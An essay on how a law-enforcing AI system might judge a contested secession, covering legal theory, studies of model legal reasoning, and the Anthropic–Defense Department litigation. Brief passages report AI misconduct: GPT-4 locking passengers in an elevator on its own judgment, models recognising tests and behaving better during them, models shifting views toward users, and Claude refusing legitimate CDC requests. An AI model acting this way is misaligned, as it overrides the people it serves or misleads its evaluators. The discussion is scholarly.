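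An AI system can therefore separate two questions. The law on the day the province declared independence determines whether it had a right to do so, and later events don't change the answer. Whether the province is now a state depends partly on who has controlled it since. A returning government can complicate this because, as Hart noted, a restored legal system may declare that its law applied throughout the interruption, even if nobody in the territory was following it. An AI system that obeyed the province's laws for a year could then turn out to have acted unlawfully for that whole year under the law of the restored union.

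### The enforcer affects who wins

Chief Justice Beadle wrote that judges do not enforce the law but "merely 'declare' it", and so play no part in a struggle for power. This was doubtful even for judges, since Smith's government kept them on and had good reason to want their approval. The argument would not apply to an enforcement AI at all. In *General Theory of Law and State*, Kelsen distinguishes law from morality by the fact that someone designated by the legal order applies coercion to wrongdoers. In the hypothetical federation, the enforcement AI applies some of that coercion.

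Beadle found as a fact that Smith's government was in effective control. That control consisted largely of police officers, civil servants and tax collectors obeying it. If one AI system had done their work in November 1965 and acted on the governor's notice of dismissal, Smith might have lost nearly all of his government that day. If it had kept obeying his ministers, it would have created the control that Beadle later relied on. Fieldsend's resignation changed almost nothing because he was one judge among several.

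Suppose, for illustration, that the province in the hypothetical case has an 80 per cent chance of keeping control if the system refuses the federal government's orders, and a 20 per cent chance if it obeys them. A system told to follow whichever side will probably prevail could justify refusing, because the province would then probably win, or obeying, because the federal government would then probably win. Each forecast is accurate if the system makes the matching choice, so better forecasting would not help it choose.

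Hart's account has a similar difficulty. If AI systems replace most officials, it is unclear whether their use of a rule counts as the shared official practice on which the law rests. If it does, whoever writes the AI systems' instructions could immediately change the rule of recognition. If it does not, only the practice of the few people who give the instructions matters, and a split among them would divide the whole system at once.

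Dworkin's view avoids the circle because it holds that whether a secession is lawful does not depend on who wins. An AI system could also avoid the circle without accepting his theory, by judging the secession under the law in force just before it was declared. But that is nearly always the union's law, and few unions allow a member to leave unilaterally. A system that followed this rule in 1776 would have enforced British law against the American colonies.

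## How well do AI models judge contested legal questions?

An enforcement AI that judged a secession by the law in force the day before would still have to interpret that law correctly. It would have to draw on the relevant texts and rulings, and it might have to predict how a court would decide. Where lawyers can defend more than one reading, it would also have to choose between them or recognise that the law does not settle the question. Recent AI models can recall a great deal of law and predict some kinds of court decision well. They are much less reliable at choosing between defensible readings, because their answers can change with the model, the wording of the question or the language.

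### Knowing the law and predicting a court

In a lecture in April 2026, the legal scholar Eric Posner described an experiment on choice of law, the rules a court uses to decide which jurisdiction's law applies to a case. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. This is encouraging, since an enforcement AI also has to work out which law applies. But a court in an ordinary choice-of-law case starts from its own jurisdiction's rules, and nobody disputes that those rules bind it. In a secession, the province and the federation would each start from its own rules.

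Models can also argue a case well. Contributors to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, put questions from the appeal in *TikTok v. Garland* to a newer model. On one question, its first answer contained arguments that the government's lawyer had developed only after a judge pressed him. But the model showed a weakness when a question included a made-up holding. This matters for an enforcement AI because the orders it receives may also contain false legal claims. Politicians misstate rulings, as Putin did with the Kosovo opinion, and a federal order could falsely state that the supreme court had banned referendums on independence.

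The best recent evidence on prediction comes from criminal sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average sentence as a benchmark, because nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did. But judges' sentences vary, so anyone who reliably gives a middling sentence will land near the average. There is no similar pool of secession decisions to average. A system using the predictive approach would have to forecast rulings as novel as the Canadian court's finding of a duty to negotiate.

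### A judge that follows precedent

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Its four versions varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had behaved similarly, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model act more like a human judge, and none worked.

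An AI system may have to act against popular politicians, so it seems to be an advantage that sympathy doesn't affect its judgments. But relying on precedent helps less when there is none, as is often the case with secession.

In his lecture, Posner suggested that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges. He also doubted that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its decision. If an enforcement AI refused to freeze the province's accounts and cited three cases, a court reviewing the refusal could check the cases but could not assume they explained it. Posner still wants a human to decide close calls, so that people can argue about the decision.

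### Five models, 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) describes a conversation in which GPT-4 played a robot operating an elevator. It had to obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. An earlier passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and a government order to stay indoors. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their safety. It later released them, reasoning that holding them longer might do more harm than good. The rule against harm can support either decision, and GPT-4 had detained the couple because of an order it had only heard about from a passenger.

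For their main experiment, He and colleagues took 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The figure was above 85 per cent for two rules, one about equality and fair treatment and the other requiring a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

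One dissenter in five counts as disagreement here, and many of these rules are vaguer than a typical statute. But constitutions are vague too. The law professors Coan and Surden (2025) list "glittering generalities" among the features that distinguish constitutional interpretation. An instruction not to use force against a member that "lawfully leaves" is no more precise than most of the 56 rules.

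He and colleagues then tried two remedies. They measured disagreement by Shannon entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of interpreters who give answer y. On a yes-or-no question, with logarithms to base 2, D is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. If one of twelve interpreters dissents, D is about 0.41.

One way the researchers tried to reduce disagreement was to tell the models how to interpret the rules. They wrote twelve instructions based on lawyers' methods, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose, and tested them in 5,000 conversations on the five rules that had divided the models most. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no such instruction. The effect varied, though, and only a few methods helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

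The method used to interpret a constitution could decide part of a secession dispute. If Canada's constitution is read in light of its underlying principles, it imposes a duty to negotiate with a province that votes to leave, but a narrow reading does not support that duty. When not told which method to use, all five models leaned towards broad readings.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations under each of the twelve methods, so that the researchers could keep the wording that caused the least disagreement. They did this for the five rules on which the methods conflicted most:

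| Subject of the rule | Average disagreement before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large improvements, but a single model played all twelve interpreters, so they do not show that different models would agree. Some of the agreement also came from weaker requirements. The original rule required a model to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, whereas the new one only forbids it to promote or condone them. A reply that never mentions torture clearly satisfies the new rule but may not satisfy the old one. Most of the seven people who checked the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that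 a more consistent rule may not be the one its author intended.

Someone drafting instructions for an enforcement AI could use the same technique. If they replaced "lawfully leaves" with "leaves under a constitutional amendment already in force", models would probably agree about nearly every case, but the instruction would protect far fewer departing members.

### The wording of the question

In an American insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked AI models whether "landscaping" covers installing an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that models learn from so much ordinary writing that they can help show how people use words. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea on 15 models, asking about each of 138 invented insurance disputes in nine ways. One version asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no", another asked "no or yes", and others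 asked whether the model agreed that the customer was not covered.

That produced 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. The model reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only nine of these combinations. GPT-4 did better than most, reaching the same conclusion under at least seven wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. For one large Llama model, changing "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered" moved the share of pro-customer conclusions by 46 percentage points.

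Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with people, using about 30 human answers per dispute. At its best, GPT-4 could predict the majority's view 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered". In one dispute, a bathtub full of paint leaked through a floor, and the policy covered water escaping from an "internal source". Only 17 per cent of people thought the policy applied, but GPT-4 strongly favoured cover.

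These numbers probably overstate the problem for current models. The researchers deliberately chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, and they scored the first word of the answer, which left no room for reasoning. Some of the wordings also contain double negatives that confuse people. A stronger model that reasons before it answers should handle negation much better.

A harder problem is that someone with a stake in the answer may choose the wording. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which a user rephrases a question until the model gives the desired answer. In the hypothetical case, the federal government could ask its system whether the province is in rebellion, while the province would want the question to be whether its people have exercised their right to self-determination. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the broader hope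 that treating a model's output as evidence of a text's meaning will make judging more objective.

### When the two sides speak different languages

Several studies have found that models answer questions about disputed territory differently depending on the language of the question. Many regions that try to secede have their own language, as Quebec and Catalonia do, so an AI system might receive the federal order in one language and the province's reply in another.

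*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduces BorderLines, a set of questions about 251 disputed territories in 49 languages. GPT-4 named the country that controlled a territory 76.9 per cent of the time when asked in that country's language, and 63.2 per cent of the time when asked in a rival claimant's language. It assigned Crimea to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. Telling it to answer as a UN peacekeeper halved the gap between languages, and it then assigned Crimea to Ukraine in both languages. Telling it to answer as a citizen of the claimant country widened the gap.

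Models newer than GPT-4 have improved on some of these questions. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues. Seven of the models could also answer in translation, and six of those seven, including GPT-5, sided with Ukraine on Crimea under every method of asking, including translation. But across the seven disputes for which the researchers used both sides' languages, the models reversed their stance with the language in 36.7 per cent of cases. On the Aegean islands, for example, GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish.

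A model's answers also seem to depend on its developer's country. The answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, supported Beijing's position on all five questions about China, including whether China is justified in governing Tibet. Most of the other models gave the opposite answer on most of these questions. A federation that bought its enforcement AI from a domestic company might get a system already biased in its favor.

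Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. The study reports language bias in 15 of them, but its results show different scores in the two languages for only 12. Only DeepSeek Chat's difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046). An exact test, which suits such small numbers better, would give p = 0.125, so even that difference could be due to chance.

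Ko is also a member of Taiwan's legislature, and the scoring reflects a position on the dispute. A response passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and avoided a list of phrases associated with Beijing. A response that accurately quoted Beijing's claim could therefore fail. The study is better evidence of which models' answers match Taiwan's view than of which models' answers describe Taiwan's legal status correctly.

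Alali and colleagues suggest that models learn each side's account from text in that side's language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of state media, compares coverage of the 2014 referendum in Crimea. Russian outlets reported support of 96 to 97 per cent for "reunification", while Ukrainian outlets described an "illegitimate annexation" under pressure from the Russian military. A model that learned about the vote mainly from one side's articles would absorb different facts, as well as different opinions, from a model that learned mainly from the other's.

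In most of these questions, the model had to pick a side or say who owned a place without being given any legal texts. Language may matter less when a model has the relevant judgments in front of it. For example, the Supreme Court of Canada publishes its rulings in both English and French, so a system could read an official text in either. An operator could also ask the same question in both languages before acting. Different answers would be a clear warning, though matching answers could still be wrong if the model had learned the same mistake in both languages.

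### No direct test of secession

No published study appears to have tested whether models can judge the legality of a secession. In the closest study, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers on five topics, including Catalan independence. In each conversation, a scripted user revealed some political views in small talk, asked for the system's position and pressed twice for a direct answer.

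Timoneda measured whether the system took a position and whether that position shifted towards the user's, which tests political opinion rather than legal knowledge. A system could express support for Catalan independence and still correctly state that Spain's Constitutional Court had annulled the referendum law.

In the findings on abortion, another contested topic, OpenAI's system moved towards the views of every kind of user, while Google's refused to take a position with anyone. An older version of xAI's Grok accommodated both liberal and conservative users, but a newer one accommodated conservative users and not liberal ones. An enforcement AI could always identify its user, which would be the government giving the orders. If it tended to agree with its user, the union would have an advantage before any legal argument began, and a software update during the crisis could change the size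 of that advantage.

Researchers could easily test models directly by giving them the Canadian opinion, the Clarity Act and Bill 99, and asking whether a 52 per cent vote obliges Ottawa to negotiate. They could ask in both English and French, and tell the model that it works for Ottawa in half of the runs and for Quebec in the other half. The right response is that no court has settled the point, so a confident yes or no would count as a failure.

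### The same reading everywhere

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes what happens when a model settles on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones. The paper accepts that people and institutions do this all the time, and that models often have to. But one model may give the same reading to an enormous number of users, who tend to treat its confident prose as final. A model's choice also usually lacks the procedure, named author and means of appeal that typically come with a court's or an agency's choice.

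In Alberta, two judges read the same provision differently, which showed that its meaning was open to argument. If the police, the banks and the border service all used copies of one model, they would all adopt the same reading, and people might never learn that it was open to doubt.

Consulting several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that a legal question has a right answer and that each of five models has a 70 per cent chance of finding it. If their errors are independent, a majority of the five will be right about 84 per cent of the time. If the five always agree, they will be right 70 per cent of the time, the same as one model alone. Real models fall between these two cases. Alali and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5, two models from the same developer, took the same side on all 24 issues.

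Agreement among models also does not show that the law has only one answer. When Alali and colleagues asked in English which side was justified over the Aegean islands, all nine models chose Greece. But GPT-4o-mini changed sides when asked in Turkish, so the agreement in English did not prove that Turkey had no defensible case. A split between models that have read the same legal texts is more informative to an operator, because it means either that some of them are wrong or that the texts support more than one reading.

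Stronger models will probably make fewer mistakes, such as inventing a ruling or misreading a negative, but they will still have to choose between defensible readings. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) notes that O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open whether an AI should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. She argues that following the spirit requires moral judgment, which raises the same difficulty as Dworkin's theory. She proposes a benchmark for legal compliance but warns that capable models can recognise a test and behave better during it. A system that passed every test on secession before a crisis might therefore act differently when a government ordered it to close a real border.

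## Should the system follow the government that gives the order?

An AI model's answer on whether a contested secession is lawful can depend on how the question is worded or which company built the model. To avoid relying on that answer, the system could instead follow the legal view of the government that runs it. In the hypothetical case, federal ministers and their lawyers would decide that the vote was void, and the system would freeze the accounts and close the crossings on that basis.

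### The case for deference

Ministers answer to a parliament and to voters for the orders they give. If they suppress a secession they should have allowed, voters can remove them and a new government can reopen talks. Nobody can vote out an AI system that overrules ministers on a constitutional question.

Governments also need unity of command. Suppose the banks' system concludes that the province left unlawfully and the border service's system concludes that it left lawfully. The accounts would freeze while the roads stayed open, a policy no minister chose. If provincial leaders thought the federal systems might refuse to enforce federal orders, they might also take risks they would otherwise avoid.

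A third argument is that governments have to interpret the law every day, mostly without a judge. O'Keefe and colleagues note that many of the legal rules that bind the American executive are unlikely to reach a court. The same is true of some questions in a secession dispute. The Supreme Court of Canada, for example, declined to supervise the negotiations that would follow a clear vote in Quebec. On such questions, a government's lawyers may be the only people with a duty to give it an answer.

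### The Office of Legal Counsel

American presidents can issue interpretations of the law that bind the whole executive branch. They usually leave this to the attorney general, who leaves it to the Office of Legal Counsel, a small group of lawyers in the Department of Justice. An agency that asks the office whether it may do something treats the answer as binding, even if its own lawyers disagree. Jeremiah Black did much the same job when he advised President Buchanan on secession in 1860. In February 2025 President Trump reinforced the arrangement with an executive order that binds all executive branch employees, in their official work, to the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general.

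An enforcement AI would be easy to build on this model. It would look up the office's opinion on the secession and act on it. The office could write an opinion in days if it had to.

The office's record is a reason for caution. In August 2002 it advised that physical pain inflicted in an interrogation counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. The CIA waterboarded prisoners with the office's approval. A new head of the office, Jack Goldsmith, withdrew the opinion in 2004. Government lawyers can correct their own side's mistakes, but an AI system that followed the office in 2003 would have treated waterboarding as lawful. A president can also follow other lawyers' advice instead. In 2011 Barack Obama continued air operations over Libya past a statutory time limit, relying on other government lawyers even though the office's acting head disagreed with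 them.

O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law requiring the executive to use law-following AI would intrude on the president's power to interpret the law, but leave the question open. A defender of that power could argue that the Constitution gives executive authority to one president, and that if Congress made him use software that could reject his reading of the law, it would be placing a veto inside his own branch. An opponent could reply that the Constitution also requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Congress already makes it a crime for officials to wilfully violate people's constitutional rights, and soldiers must already disobey some orders.

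The second argument seems stronger for orders that a human official would have to refuse. A mandate limited to those orders would leave the president with as much authority over software as he has over people. The argument is weaker for a disputed constitutional question, on which a human official would normally follow the office.

### A party to the dispute

The government that gives the orders is one of the two sides in a secession. Its lawyers may be careful and honest, but the province has no more reason to accept their opinion than the federal government has to accept the provincial parliament's.

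The argument from democratic accountability is also weaker here, because both governments have voters. Federal ministers answer to the whole federation, most of whose people may live outside the province, while provincial ministers answer to the people who held the referendum. The two sides disagree about which electorate should decide, so anyone who appeals to accountability has already chosen one.

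A government can be a party to the dispute and still be right about the law, as Spain's was about Spanish law in 2017. But a system that always accepted its government's reading would enforce that reading even when it was wrong. The instruction not to use force against a member that lawfully leaves would then have no effect, since a government that wanted to stop a lawful exit would only need a legal opinion calling it unlawful. By its own assessment, the system would never break the law, but it could carry out many of the same orders as the AI henchmen that O'Keefe and colleagues warn against.

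If the province ran its own system under the same rule, that system would treat the declaration of independence as lawful and protect the ministries from the federal police. Both systems would be following their instructions correctly while working against each other at the same road crossing.

### The rule for soldiers

Armies have long had to decide how much legal judgment to expect from people who carry out orders. Most allow only a narrow exception to obedience. Under American military law, a soldier may assume that an order is lawful and disobeys it at his own risk, unless it is patently illegal, such as one to commit a crime. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order can usually plead that order as a defence, but not if he knew it was unlawful or if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

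The treaty that created the International Criminal Court has a similar rule for war crimes. A subordinate who was legally obliged to obey, and did not know the order was unlawful, has a defence unless the order was manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

In October 1958, an Israeli military court gave the best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order. Two years earlier, border police had shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers of Kafr Qasim who were coming home from work, unaware that the army had made their curfew earlier. The judges wrote that such an order has a "black flag" flying over it, meaning that anyone could see it was illegal without studying law.

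An order's legal background rarely puts it in this category. In 1995 Michael New, an American army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia. He argued that the deployment was illegal because Congress had not approved it. The military judge treated the legality of the deployment as a political question and ruled that the order to wear the insignia was lawful. New received a bad-conduct discharge, and the highest American military court upheld his conviction in 2001. Even a serious argument against the deployment would not have entitled him to refuse the order.

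An order against a departing member would usually resemble the one New refused. Lawyers disagree about the legality of most secessions, so an order to close a boundary would rarely be manifestly unlawful on the ground that the province had a right to leave. In the hypothetical case, a system held to the soldier's standard would accept the federal government's view of the 54 per cent vote and close the crossings. It would do the same in Quebec even if Ottawa had refused to negotiate after a clear vote.

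The standard would protect a departing member only where the right to leave is plain, and governments are least likely to resist an exit in those cases. In Nevis, officials could certify that two-thirds of voters had chosen to leave and that the Assembly had followed the procedure. By January 2021, the United Kingdom had indisputably left the European Union, and the transition period in which EU customs rules still applied there had ended. An order to collect EU customs duties at Dover by force would have been manifestly unlawful.

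The standard does more to limit the means of enforcement. A system would have to refuse an order to fire on people queuing to vote, whether or not the vote was lawful. It would probably obey an order to freeze the organisers' household savings without a hearing, since an ordinary person might not know that the law requires one.

A developer could reasonably set a higher standard for an AI system than for a soldier. Armies excuse young, frightened soldiers who have seconds to decide and no chance to look up the law. An AI system can read the statute on asset freezes before it acts, so its developer could require it to refuse orders that would be obviously unlawful to a competent lawyer. It would then refuse to freeze assets without a judge's order if the statute plainly required one. The higher standard would make little difference to whether the system could judge a secession lawful, because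 competent lawyers disagree about that.

Civil servants are a less useful model. O'Keefe and colleagues note that American civil servants have a right to refuse unlawful orders, but that the nature and extent of this right are unclear. The Mossos d'Esquadra in Catalonia could rely on a judge's order when their political superiors wanted the referendum to go ahead. A federal bank regulator in the hypothetical case might have only the minister's instruction.

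### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the American company Anthropic and the US government fought in court over limits on the government's use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for defence work ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the Department use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Judge Rita Lin's ruling of 27 August in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out this history, most of it undisputed.

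The Department held that the law should be the only limit. Emil Michael, who led its negotiations, wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown when it insisted on terms that would constrain the Department "beyond what is in the law". Pete Hegseth, the secretary, accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations.

Anthropic accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Department move to another supplier. But Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous weapons. It also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

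On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

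Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The Department then issued formal designations under two statutes. Anthropic sued in California and in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under the second statute.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
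|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Temporarily blocked the president's order, the contractor ban and the first designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | District court, California | Held the president's order, the contractor ban and the first designation unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

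After the April decision, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic was excluded from Defense Department contracts but could keep working with other agencies. Military contractors could use Claude, though not in their work for the Department.

Lin found in August that the government had violated the constitutional right to free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the government had not given the company a hearing beforehand, and that the first statute did not authorise what Hegseth had done. She rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had exceeded his powers.

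In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority took a different view of the Department's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, not for its opinions on regulating AI. The statutes also differ. The second is easier to apply to an American company because it covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", while the first covers sabotage by "an adversary".

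Neither case is over. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed against the March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The government was expected to appeal against the August ruling as well, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

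### What the courts left open

Lin accepted that the Department may choose its suppliers, and her orders did not require it to buy Claude. The D.C. Circuit let the Department exclude a supplier that would not accept its terms. Neither court ruled on whether Anthropic's two limits were wise, whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to force a company to remove them, or who decides whether a use is lawful if the company and the government disagree.

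That last question matters most for secession, but the two sides did not have to face it because Anthropic was defending limits that went further than the law. A law-following AI that refused to close a boundary would be claiming only that the order was illegal. The phrase "all lawful uses" would seem to allow such a refusal, but it leaves open who decides what is lawful, and a department that insists on the phrase presumably expects its own lawyers to decide.

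It also matters whether the limit is written into a contract or trained into the model. Lin found that the restrictions on the Defense Department were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not see what the Department asked Claude to do. If a contract barred a government from using a system against a lawful secession, the company might learn of a breach only after the roads had closed. A refusal trained into the model would take effect at once. Something similar happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

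Katsas wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He counted such refusals in the Department's favour, as part of the support for finding a security risk. If that reasoning stands, a government could use it to reject a law-following AI because it might refuse an order. Congress could prevent this by requiring agencies to use law-following systems, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose for high-stakes government work.

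### The developer as interpreter

If neither the government nor the AI model's own judgment is a safe guide, the company that trains the model may end up interpreting the law. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 includes the rule of law and legitimate authority among the values Claude should weigh. It gives more detailed guidance on seizures of power. Anthropic reasons that people who tried to take power illegitimately have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. It wants Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether that power remains subject to real checks, and whether the person is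 acting openly.

These tests do not give a clear answer about the hypothetical province, because a model could reasonably find fault with either side. The province's parliament has acted openly and held a vote, but it may be evading the federal constitution. The federal government was elected and faces courts and a free press, but it wants to arrest its opponents.

Anthropic's constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone to seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control. Anthropic intends them mainly for flagrant cases, so they work much like the rule on manifestly unlawful orders. They probably wouldn't cover an order to close a provincial boundary. The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, and a government might well buy a specialised one, such as Claude Gov, which the Defense Department used.

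OpenAI's Model Spec, as it stood in late 2025, requires its models to comply with applicable laws. It also rules out using them for mass surveillance, persecution or eroding participation in civic processes. The province could argue that arresting the organisers of a referendum erodes civic participation. The federal government could reply that the referendum was illegal and the model must comply with the law. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from its customers, but it does not specify whose laws are "applicable" when two governments claim the same territory.

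Critics object that a company has no mandate to settle a constitutional dispute. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Department in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical technology is an operational risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department, "not a tech company".

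The objection would be even stronger in a secession. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, so if Canada used either company's model, people in San Francisco whom neither Canadians nor Quebecers elected could influence whether Quebec was able to leave. Outsiders would also find it hard to check how a developer had trained a model to treat secession. Government lawyers told Lin at a hearing in July that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Department to evaluate as it would hardware, according to *Judge* (Huamani, 2026). A departing member would face the same difficulty.

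If a developer's rules leave out secession, a model trained to be helpful will tend to do what its customer asks, which favours whichever government bought it. But a developer can set limits without judging who is right. It could publish a list of acts that the system will refuse in any dispute, such as firing on voters or making arrests without the legal authority that police would need. Legislators could debate the list and turn it into law, which would answer much of the objection that developers lack a mandate to set such limits.

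One developer's list would not bind its competitors. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic. But changing suppliers takes longer than signing a contract. Hegseth allowed the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude, while the province in the hypothetical case has set a date for independence thirty days away. If the federal government discovered its system's limits only when it ordered the crossings closed, it would probably not have time to replace the system.

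## Should the system follow a court, and whose court?

A court is the obvious alternative to following the government or the developer, because judges neither give the orders nor sell the software. In the hypothetical case, however, no judge has ruled when the federal government orders its system to freeze the province's accounts. The system could predict the ruling or look to another body that both sides might accept. Either way, someone has to choose the court, and the federation and the province will choose different ones.

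### Forecasting the ruling

O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways for a law-following AI to work out what the law requires. It could rely on its own reading of the legal materials, but they worry that this might lead it to "radically unorthodox" conclusions, and that a system ready to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. They find it more appealing for the system to predict how a court would probably decide and act on that. This approach bases the system's conclusions on the expected decisions of people who already have the authority to settle legal disputes. It can also work where the law is indeterminate, since a court that takes the case has to decide it.

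In 1997, a system might have concluded for itself that a majority in Quebec could override Canada's constitution. A scholar could publish that theory without much risk, but a system that acted on it would have relied on an argument the Supreme Court rejected a year later.

The idea of law as prediction goes back to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who suggested in 1897 that anyone who wants to know the law should look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about what the courts will do to him. *Superintelligence and Law* contrasts this with Hart's view that people who accept a legal system use its rules as standards for judging their own conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues do not want an AI system to reason like the bad man, so theirs could not treat an act as legal just because it expected to escape punishment by bribing judges, hiding evidence, committing perjury or persuading the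 president to pardon it. By the same reasoning, a system that foresaw in 2017 that Spain would pardon the Catalan leaders should still have treated the referendum as unlawful.

They compare this restricted kind of prediction to an "Erie guess", named after a 1938 case. When an American federal judge must apply state law on a point the state's courts have not settled, the judge predicts how the state's highest court would rule. The judge may study that court's past decisions but may not base the prediction on a belief that one of its members takes bribes.

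The comparison with an Erie guess is less helpful for secession. Everyone accepts that Ohio's highest court has the last word on Ohio law, so a federal judge knows which court's ruling to predict. O'Keefe and colleagues write of predicting how "an appropriate court" would rule, but the two sides of a secession disagree about which court that is. Federal judges can also often avoid guessing, because most states let them send the question to the state's highest court. A government that doubts its own legal position could also ask a court where the law allows it, as Canada's did in 1996, though the answer took almost two years. But American federal courts have declined to give advisory opinions since 1793.

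Predicting how a court would rule also fails where no court will hear the question, a limit that O'Keefe and colleagues admit. For example, if a system had to predict whether Canada's judges would find that Ottawa had negotiated in good faith, the best prediction would be that they would refuse to rule.

The system could also affect the ruling without doing anything illegal. If it closed the crossings for six months and the provincial government collapsed, the judges might dismiss the case because there would be nothing left to decide. A rule against bribery and perjury would not cover this. A developer could instead tell the system to forecast how the court would rule on the facts from before the system acted.

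The court's own use of AI could create a subtler kind of influence. *Superintelligence and Law* reports that some American federal judges already use AI to research cases and draft opinions, and expects AI agents in different legal roles to run on a few underlying models. If the constitutional court's clerks drafted with the same model that ran the enforcement AI, the system would partly be forecasting its own model's output, and its forecasts might look very accurate even if the model had misread the law.

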